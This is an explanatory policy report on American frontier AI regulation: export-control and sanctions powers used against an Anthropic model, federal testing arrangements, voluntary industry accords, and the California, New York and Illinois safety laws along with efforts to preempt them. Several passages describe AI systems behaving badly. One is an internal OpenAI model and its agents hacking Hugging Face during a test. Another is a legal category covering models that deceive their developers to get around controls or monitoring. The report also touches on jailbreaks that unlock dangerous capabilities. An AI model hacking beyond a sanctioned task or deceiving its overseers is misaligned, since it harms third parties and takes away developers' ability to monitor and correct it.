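The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for economic sanctions, lets the president restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. In one respect it fits better than export law. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so the government would not have to show that remote use of a model is an export.

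Another problem is that an amendment to the Act protects "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers belong in that category. The president could try to rely on an existing emergency over foreign threats to American information technology, but the order declaring it was written for imports, and a ban on foreign use of an American model concerns exports. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that this route would be even weaker legally than the one Lutnick took.

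Both statutes also depend on a foreign connection, so they give the president little authority to prevent Americans from misusing an American model.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, has no power to demand a model or block one. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The department created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. Because no statute established it, a commerce secretary could reorganize or close it, subject to any conditions in its budget.

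CAISI tests major models before and after release under agreements with their developers, the first of which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. The tests can have consequences if another part of Commerce acts on the results. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable 5, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the model's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with an emergency order against the old safeguards.

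The executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a second channel for testing. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks:

- They had to design classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
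- They had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to R Street, a free-market think tank.

The tests concern only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements if the developer consented.

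Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. This probably didn't contradict the order in law, though many commentators thought it did. The disclaimer limits only its own section, and the order elsewhere preserves all of agencies' existing statutory powers, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

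The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them would show attackers what to look for. That reason applies less to the framework's procedures, such as who chooses the trusted partners and what happens if the government dislikes a test result. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details.

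OpenAI's experience shows how the process worked before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 but limited it at the government's request. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released the model to a small group of partners and gave the government their names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news". On 8 July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. No public order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models overnight.

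### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now in effect licenses new models without a statute, because it decides what standards they must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that another administration might have treated Mythos 5 the same way. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of checks, and gives the hypothetical example of an administration granting early access to one political party's national committee but not the other's.

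Critics on the right are about as harsh. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the process with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medicines. Londoño dislikes that system too, but notes that the FDA must decide on technical grounds and that companies have some way to object. If the White House holds back a model, the developer may never learn what made it too dangerous or what would make it safe enough.

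The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the export order responded to a particular risk. Kessler told the House that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. That remark rather undercuts the claim that the route is voluntary, as does Lutnick's announcement of Fable 5's return. He described the government's work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

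"Licensing" isn't quite the right word for this, because a developer can release a frontier model without telling anyone in Washington and break no federal licensing rule, whereas a company that operates a nuclear reactor without a licence is breaking the law from the first day. The developer may hear nothing from the government unless someone complains. The pressure is strongest on companies with a lot to lose, such as Anthropic, which had filed for a stock market listing weeks before the letter, and weaker on developers the government has not noticed. This is nearly backwards as a safety measure, because the best-known companies are the most likely to be testing their models already.

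Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Proposals for such a power are before Congress.

### Promises from companies

The June dispute ended with a new classifier and a set of commitments from Anthropic. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) summarizes the commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, and supply computing power for the testing.

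These promises have some force because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them. But he did not define a breach or provide for a hearing. The promises apply only to Anthropic, and because the full terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping them.

A promise a company makes on its own is easier to withdraw. For years Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

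The change is defensible. If the most careful developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may build the same dangerous models anyway. But this argument applies to nearly every burdensome precaution in a close race, when no company has a significant lead. A pledge with this exception is therefore weakest when competition is most likely to make companies careless. A law that applied to all American developers would remove much of the excuse, though not the part that concerns China.

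Anthropic did not break any law by changing its policy. Even the federal ban on deceptive practices would be hard to apply, because a company that announces a change may not have deceived anyone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has a similar weakness. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An outside auditor could be a real improvement, particularly at companies that have never had one. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If a company dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome report, the government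 could not penalise it under the accord.

### The models that existing powers would miss

The Fable 5 order stopped Americans from using the model only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' passports could comply with the same order and keep serving every American. If the man in the earlier example who wants to make a biological weapon were a citizen, he could keep asking the model for help. Identity checks would in effect protect a company against the government's strongest tool.

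Export law is even weaker against open models, whose weights anyone can download, because it generally exempts what is already public. If Commerce learned of a planned release in time, it might send a letter before the weights were published. A letter sent afterwards would achieve little, since people around the world would already have copies.

A model can also be dangerous before its developer releases it, as was the internal model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face during OpenAI's test. The government could have used an is-informed letter to keep OpenAI's foreign employees away from that model, which might have disrupted the work, but it could not simply have used the letter to order the American staff to stop the test. The June framework might not have helped either, because its access period is tied to a planned release.

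Even where the powers apply, officials must first learn of the danger. In June they learned of it from Amazon, a business partner of the developer, and only after the model was on the market. The 2023 order would have routinely given them test results. Officials now rely on what a developer chooses to show them or what a third party happens to discover.

The Fable 5 case did not produce a safety standard either. Commerce has never published what level of hacking ability is too high, how strong a model's safeguards must be, or how it would weigh a jailbreak that unlocks abilities other models offer without one. Anthropic is drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, and how easy it is to find and use. The scale could be useful to regulators,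 but for now the companies they would regulate are writing it, and no law requires anyone to use it.

The Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date, so the next president will inherit the power that Lutnick used, along with the doubts about it, but no duty to use it. He or she could revoke the June order, close CAISI's testing programme and let the accord lapse, just as Trump ended the 2023 reports. A developer could then stop testing its models for catastrophic risk without breaking any federal rule.

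## What do state laws require that federal law does not?

A developer that stopped testing its models for catastrophic risk might well break California law, though not federal law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit. Only California's law was in force on 4 December 2026. None of the three laws limits how much risk a model may pose or lets the state block its release.

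### Three similar laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws follow it closely, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which identifies the Illinois law's audit requirement as a notable difference from the other two laws.

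All three state laws define catastrophic risk much as the FRONTIER Act does, but they leave out a model's help with a cyber weapon. If a hacker used a model to write malware and then directed the attack himself, he could cause billions of dollars in damage and the definitions still wouldn't cover it. The Commerce Department had a similar concern about Fable 5.

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. These duties would not apply to a new laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had few customers. The table compares the laws against the six jobs of a safety law.

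| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California |
| 1. Assess and mitigate risk | Large developers write a safety framework and follow it | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California |
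| 2. Disclose | Publish the framework and a report on each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a filing on ownership and contacts every two years | Same, plus a yearly filing on ownership and contacts |
| 3. Report incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
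| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on safety risks | None in the Act | For staff who work on safety risks |
| 4. Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
| 5. Power to stop a model | None | None | None |
| 6. Liability to victims | No new right to sue | No new right to sue | No new right to sue |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
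| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services for missing filings | Attorney general; state emergency management agency for missing filings |

A large developer has to explain in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the precautions it takes above them, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company sets the thresholds and precautions itself, but it has to comply with them once it has published them. The attorney general can therefore enforce the company's own promises, which nobody can do under the White House accord.

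Suppose a large developer's own tests show that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, as in the earlier example. SB 53 would require the developer to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the day of release, though it could redact details to protect public safety or its trade secrets. It could still release the model unless its framework prohibited the release. If the developer had committed in its framework to a certain safeguard for such a model, releasing the model without it would violate state law.

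The developer could rewrite the framework first. If it deleted a promise to pause development, like the one Anthropic dropped from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, California would require it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the justification would not need anyone's approval.

The state laws do more than the federal arrangements to address unreleased models. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This requirement is meant for models like the internal OpenAI model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

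Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, report incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clause in each law covers only large developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under that clause.

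### What counts as an incident

The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

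The injury condition greatly narrows the reporting requirement. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Mythos 5, none of the three laws would require Anthropic to report the theft until somebody was hurt. By then it would probably be too late to change passwords or warn likely targets. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the House draft of June 2026 did not require actual harm.

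Nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack either, so OpenAI's duty to report it to California would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack. OpenAI could argue that the agents exploited weaknesses in software and deceived nobody, or that nothing they did made a catastrophe materially more likely. The argument could go either way, and a company would have only 15 days to decide whether to report.

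New York and Illinois have improved on California's deadline for reporting incidents. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot delay the report by putting off its own conclusion. But the shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of an incident.

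All three laws also include clauses for a possible federal reporting system. California and New York may let developers meet the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would extend this option to its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also required outside audits. There is currently little federal law to which these clauses could apply.

### Employees and auditors

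California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities about a violation of the state's Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can therefore report such a danger even if the developer has broken no law.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In California, but not Illinois, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But a marketing manager or ordinary programmer who happens to discover a danger is protected only by California's general whistleblower law.

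From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with its framework and its publication duties. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor does not assess the quality of the framework, so a company that has promised only to "consider" outside testing can consider it, decide against it, and still pass.

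California has taken a different approach to auditing with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how private verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The assessments under SB 813 are voluntary. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, says the Government Operations Agency will run the system from 1 January 2027 and, among other duties, ensure that the organizations have suitable expertise.

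An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for compliance and more demanding ones for safety, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law lets developers choose whether to request an assessment. It may still be useful, because auditing frontier models is a new trade and Illinois will need people who can do it.

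### The first year of SB 53

There is little public evidence of how SB 53 has worked, partly because the statute exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, does not have to start publishing anonymized totals until 1 January 2027. Outsiders can read what companies have chosen to publish but can't tell how many incidents they have reported.

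The legislature noted in the Act that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The main change for them is that they must now continue and can be fined for not following their own frameworks. It will be harder to get useful disclosures from a company that would rather say little.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in "cursory and general terms", although Musk often warns publicly that AI could destroy humanity. Bullock sees no realistic way to make xAI match the detail that its competitors typically provide. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company approaches each subject, which a sentence or two can do. A vague framework is also harder to violate, so xAI may run less legal risk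 than a competitor that makes specific promises.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical, and both must cover the same ten subjects. But New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, so from January the state's attorney general could argue that xAI's framework is not detailed enough to comply. A court would have to decide how much detail is enough, unless New York's new AI office settles the question first by regulation.

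SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under the Act. His November suit against OpenAI may show how a court would handle similar claims under SB 53, even if the suit rests on other laws.

Another weakness is that the penalties are small. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and far less for the market leaders. In the earlier example, a safeguard that would remove a trillion-dollar risk cost $300 million. A company that promised the safeguard and then skipped it would still save money after paying the maximum fine 299 times. The fines alone won't persuade a company to take an expensive precaution. However, the attorney general may be able to count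 several violations in one episode, and a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could hurt it more than the fine.

### Can a state do this work?

Bullock approves of SB 53's light touch and considers the Illinois audit provisions well designed. But he doubts whether any state has the means to judge if a frontier developer's precautions are good enough.

Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't explicitly authorize any agency to write rules defining these for frontier AI. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The Act prohibits financial ties between the two and payment that depends on the result, but a developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different auditor the following year. Public companies also pay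 their own auditors, but a federal board sets standards for those auditors and inspects their work.

SB 53 gives its agencies even less power to make rules. The only regulations it expressly allows the Office of Emergency Services to write concern which federal reporting rules can substitute for California's. Each year from 2027, another state department will recommend changes to definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature would have to enact them.

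Bullock also argues that the federal government has far more expertise and money for complicated regulation, and that only it can realistically take charge of high-stakes national security projects. A state emergency office, for example, would not normally see the results of the classified hacking tests in the June executive order. It could receive a reassuring summary from a developer while federal officials had evidence that the model was dangerous.

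Defenders of state action reply that federal capacity does little good while Congress does not use it. Senator McNerney said Washington is "unable or unwilling" to take the lead on assessing AI's risks, according to his office. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal framework in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he argued that without such rules a few companies could escape accountability and leave ordinary people with the costs, the Daily Herald reported.

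New York's RAISE Act creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises large banks and insurers. The office can write regulations, including new reporting requirements, and large developers each pay a proportional share of its costs. Bullock accepts that such rules could strengthen the Act, but he thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep a New York financial regulator from supervising California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

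States don't need a large staff to administer much of what their laws now require. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework, and a small office can receive incident reports and pass them on. Judging whether a company's safeguards would stop a determined attacker takes far more expertise, and Bullock's argument is strong on that point. But it supports building federal capacity, not doing without state laws in the meantime, and he calls those laws an important foundation for future efforts.

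### Why Utah has no such law

Utah nearly became another state with a frontier AI law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. It also included a child protection plan for popular chatbots and would have let whistleblowers sue.

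The bill cleared a Utah House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill did not get past the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, when he will be a state senator.

The White House's letter to Utah had no legal force, and New York and Illinois adopted their final laws after Utah received it. But Republican legislators in a Republican state had obvious reasons not to fight a Republican president. Whether a state adopts a law therefore depends on its politics as well as its view of the risk. Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification, though earlier versions of its bill would have licensed the verifiers.

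At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia said that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he defends his own bill on the grounds that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted, and that Congress can learn from what they try.

### How far three states can reach

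People in Utah still get some benefit from California's SB 53, because they can read the frameworks that companies post online and because a safeguard built into a model generally protects users everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states and across the country. A company could in theory keep its model out of New York to avoid the RAISE Act's paperwork and modest fines, but it would lose business in the country's financial capital.

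The laws are also similar enough for a company to comply with all of them at once. A developer that learned of an incident at noon on a Monday would ordinarily meet every deadline by sending the same report to all three states by noon on Thursday. The three laws exempt smaller businesses from most of their duties. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that conflicting state rules could be especially costly for such businesses, which is a fair concern about AI laws in general but less so about these three.

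Other benefits are more limited to the states that passed the laws. Incident reports go to officials in California, New York or Illinois, who may share them with the federal government, but none of the laws requires them to warn a state such as Utah. The whistleblower protections of California and Illinois may not cover a safety researcher who works in Texas. If an accident injures people in Ohio, Ohio's attorney general cannot sue under SB 53.

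State laws do little to constrain some developers. If a foreign company with no American offices published the weights of a powerful model online, New York could claim that the model was operating in the state as soon as someone there ran it, but the attorney general might have no practical way to collect a fine. A domestic developer can stay outside the laws by training its models with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers or less advanced models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

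The federal government can also limit what state laws require. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secret Pentagon project could be exempt from some of its disclosure rules. The administration can also challenge state laws in court. SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the duties California imposes without replacing them.

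## What would remain if Congress barred state AI laws and added no safety rules?

Barring state AI laws without adding federal safety rules would leave frontier developers with almost no legal duty to manage catastrophic risk. California's requirements would end, as would those due to take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Developers would still face lawsuits after an accident, and perhaps another export letter like the one that shut down Fable 5. The House voted for such a bar in 2025, but the Senate rejected it. The Trump administration has since tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress.

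### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws regulating "artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems entered into interstate commerce". According to *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, a set of essays from the Institute for Law & AI, this would have blocked almost any state rule on AI, with a few exceptions.

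Supporters in the Senate renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, and applied it only to states that accepted new federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. A compromise had already collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it.

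Republicans tried again that November, circulating new preemption language, this time for the annual defence bill (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They did not publish the text, and negotiators dropped the provision before the bill passed. Outside reconciliation, a moratorium would have needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, according to LawAI's essays.

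From January, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and a large majority in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. That makes Congress unlikely, over the next two years, to bar state AI laws permanently without adding safety rules. It is easier to imagine a temporary gap, in which a bill bars state laws before its own safety rules take effect.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after the defence bill attempt had failed. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text, which contains these instructions:

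- The attorney general must form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of onerous state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- Commerce must withhold some federal broadband money from states on that list, as far as the law allows. Other agencies must consider similar conditions for their grants, and a state with an offending law might keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the money lasts.
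- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI systems alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers must draft a bill to preempt state AI laws, but not those on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

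Only the proposed reporting standard might have replaced a state duty with a federal one. But the order only told the Federal Communications Commission to "initiate a proceeding" on whether to adopt one, and it is doubtful that an agency set up to regulate broadcasters and telephone companies has authority over AI developers.

An order like this is weaker than a statute because the Constitution makes valid federal statutes, but not a president's policies, supreme over state law. A state can't enforce a law that Congress has barred, but a president who dislikes a state law can only sue and try to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or attach a condition to a grant where Congress has allowed it. The state can turn the grant down. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the order with the acts of Congress that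 preempt state rules on air fares and car emissions.

The funding conditions may still work without a court ruling, particularly in a state that needs the money more than it wants its AI law. The incentive is weaker for a rich state such as California.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. The request did not itself change anyone's legal duties.

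### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission published a draft of its policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the Federal Trade Commission's theory is that a company deceives its customers if it deliberately steers an AI system's answers towards a goal it hasn't disclosed. The commission does not count ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a fact, as deception. Under this theory, a state law that required undisclosed steering would conflict with the federal ban on deception, and the federal ban would prevail. The commission concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt any state law.

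The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example, saying that it appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, rejects the suggestion that a company could be guilty of deception for complying with a state AI law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, says that the commission cannot displace state laws that Congress has left alone, and that it would violate the First Amendment by judging the accuracy of AI outputs. Miller and Whitford (2026) report that even some supporters of preemption have doubts about the FTC's proposal to preempt state AI laws.

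Steptoe notes that the commission presents the statement as guidance, not a rule, so a state could keep enforcing its law until a court agreed with the commission. Even a court that agreed would have little reason to apply the theory to California's SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure and so makes deception less likely. For example, a developer that publishes its policy of refusing to help with pathogens has disclosed how it steers the model.

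SB 53 is more vulnerable to the order's objection to compelled disclosure. The administration could argue, without relying on the commission's theory, that making a company publish its views on catastrophic risk violates the company's freedom of speech.

### The Colorado case

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the litigation task force on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, her memo listed three grounds for challenging a state law: it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override it, or it is otherwise illegal.

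The first case concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs and health care. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI mainly argued that the law would force it to change its Grok model's output, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law regulated conduct far outside Colorado.

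Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case with its own claim that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the law made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but allowed some discrimination intended to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI.

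No judge ruled on these arguments. The two sides agreed that the legislature might soon change the law, and on 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines. It told xAI to ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado finished writing rules under the law or its replacement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the broad duty to prevent discrimination and relies on notices, explanations and human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so xAI may still return to court.

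The administration can fairly say that it got much of what it wanted without winning the lawsuit. But the suit was only one pressure on Colorado, which had already spent two years delaying the law and trying to amend it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

The case is weak evidence of how a challenge to SB 53 would go. The Justice Department did not argue preemption, and equal protection has no obvious bearing on a law about safety frameworks. xAI's argument about interstate commerce would apply more easily, but LawAI considers it weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws are generally safe from this objection unless they deliberately discriminate against out-of-state businesses. SB 53 treats Texan and Californian developers the same. xAI's objection to compelled disclosure may be the more serious threat.

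xAI has also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. In September a federal court declined to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and the company appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* tracks the case). Companies can therefore challenge state laws without the task force, though not always successfully.

In October Attorney General Todd Blanche merged the task force into a larger one on "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the new task force takes over the old one's staff and open matters, but its main purpose is to coordinate cases against people who misuse AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a memo that also puts it in charge of the department's AI-related civil suits. The department can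 still challenge state laws, but no task force has that as its "sole responsibility" anymore.

### What a bar would take away

The argument that bare preemption would leave a gap has four steps:

1. No federal statute requires frontier developers in general to assess, reduce or report catastrophic risk.
2. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to do some of these things.
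3. A bare bar would end those requirements, because the state laws single out AI, and would create none of its own.
4. Each of the six jobs of a safety law would then fall back to existing federal law, ordinary state law and companies' voluntary promises.

Companies may do more than the law requires. The major developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, and most would probably continue for a while. But a company could stop, or publish a framework and ignore it, without breaking the law. The table shows what would change if Congress exempted generally applicable laws from the bar.

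| Job | With the three state laws in force | After a bare bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess and mitigate risk | Large developers write a safety framework and follow it | No general duty; security standards for Pentagon suppliers |
| 2. Disclose | Large developers publish the framework and report on each new model | No duty to publish; misleading statements can still be illegal |
| 3. Report incidents | Developers report to the states, usually within 72 hours or 15 days; two states protect safety staff who speak up | No general duty to report a dangerous model or its loss; general whistleblower laws |
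| 4. Outside checks | Annual audit under Illinois law from 2028 | Voluntary federal testing; the auditors that companies promised in the White House accord |
| 5. Power to stop a model | Federal export controls, with doubtful authority | No change |
| 6. Liability | Negligence and other ordinary state law | Little change, if the exemption works as intended |

The losses would be in the first four jobs, because the three state laws add nothing to the last two. Most of the duties California imposes in those four are light, so a bar on state AI laws would remove less than its opponents sometimes suggest. It would also stop the states from strengthening these duties, which may matter more over ten years.

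### Stolen weights in 2027

Imagine that hackers copy the weights of a powerful model from a large Californian developer in March 2027. The developer knows from its own tests that the model is very good at breaking into computers. In June, a gang that bought the weights uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient dies.

While the state laws are in force, the developer must publish how it protects its unreleased weights and follow what it publishes. If it promises that no single employee can copy the weights and then doesn't enforce that rule, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. An engineer who works on safety incidents can warn the state about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company can't lawfully punish her for it.

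But the company doesn't have to tell any of the three states about the theft in March, because nobody has been hurt yet. The patient's death in June makes the theft reportable. New York and Illinois then require a report within 72 hours, but only if the company has learned enough to believe that its stolen model was involved, which may be hard to establish.

If Congress barred state AI laws and added no safety rules, the developer would not have had to promise any particular security, and it would not have to report the theft to a state, even after the death. The engineer would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. That might not help her, because the company may not have broken any law.

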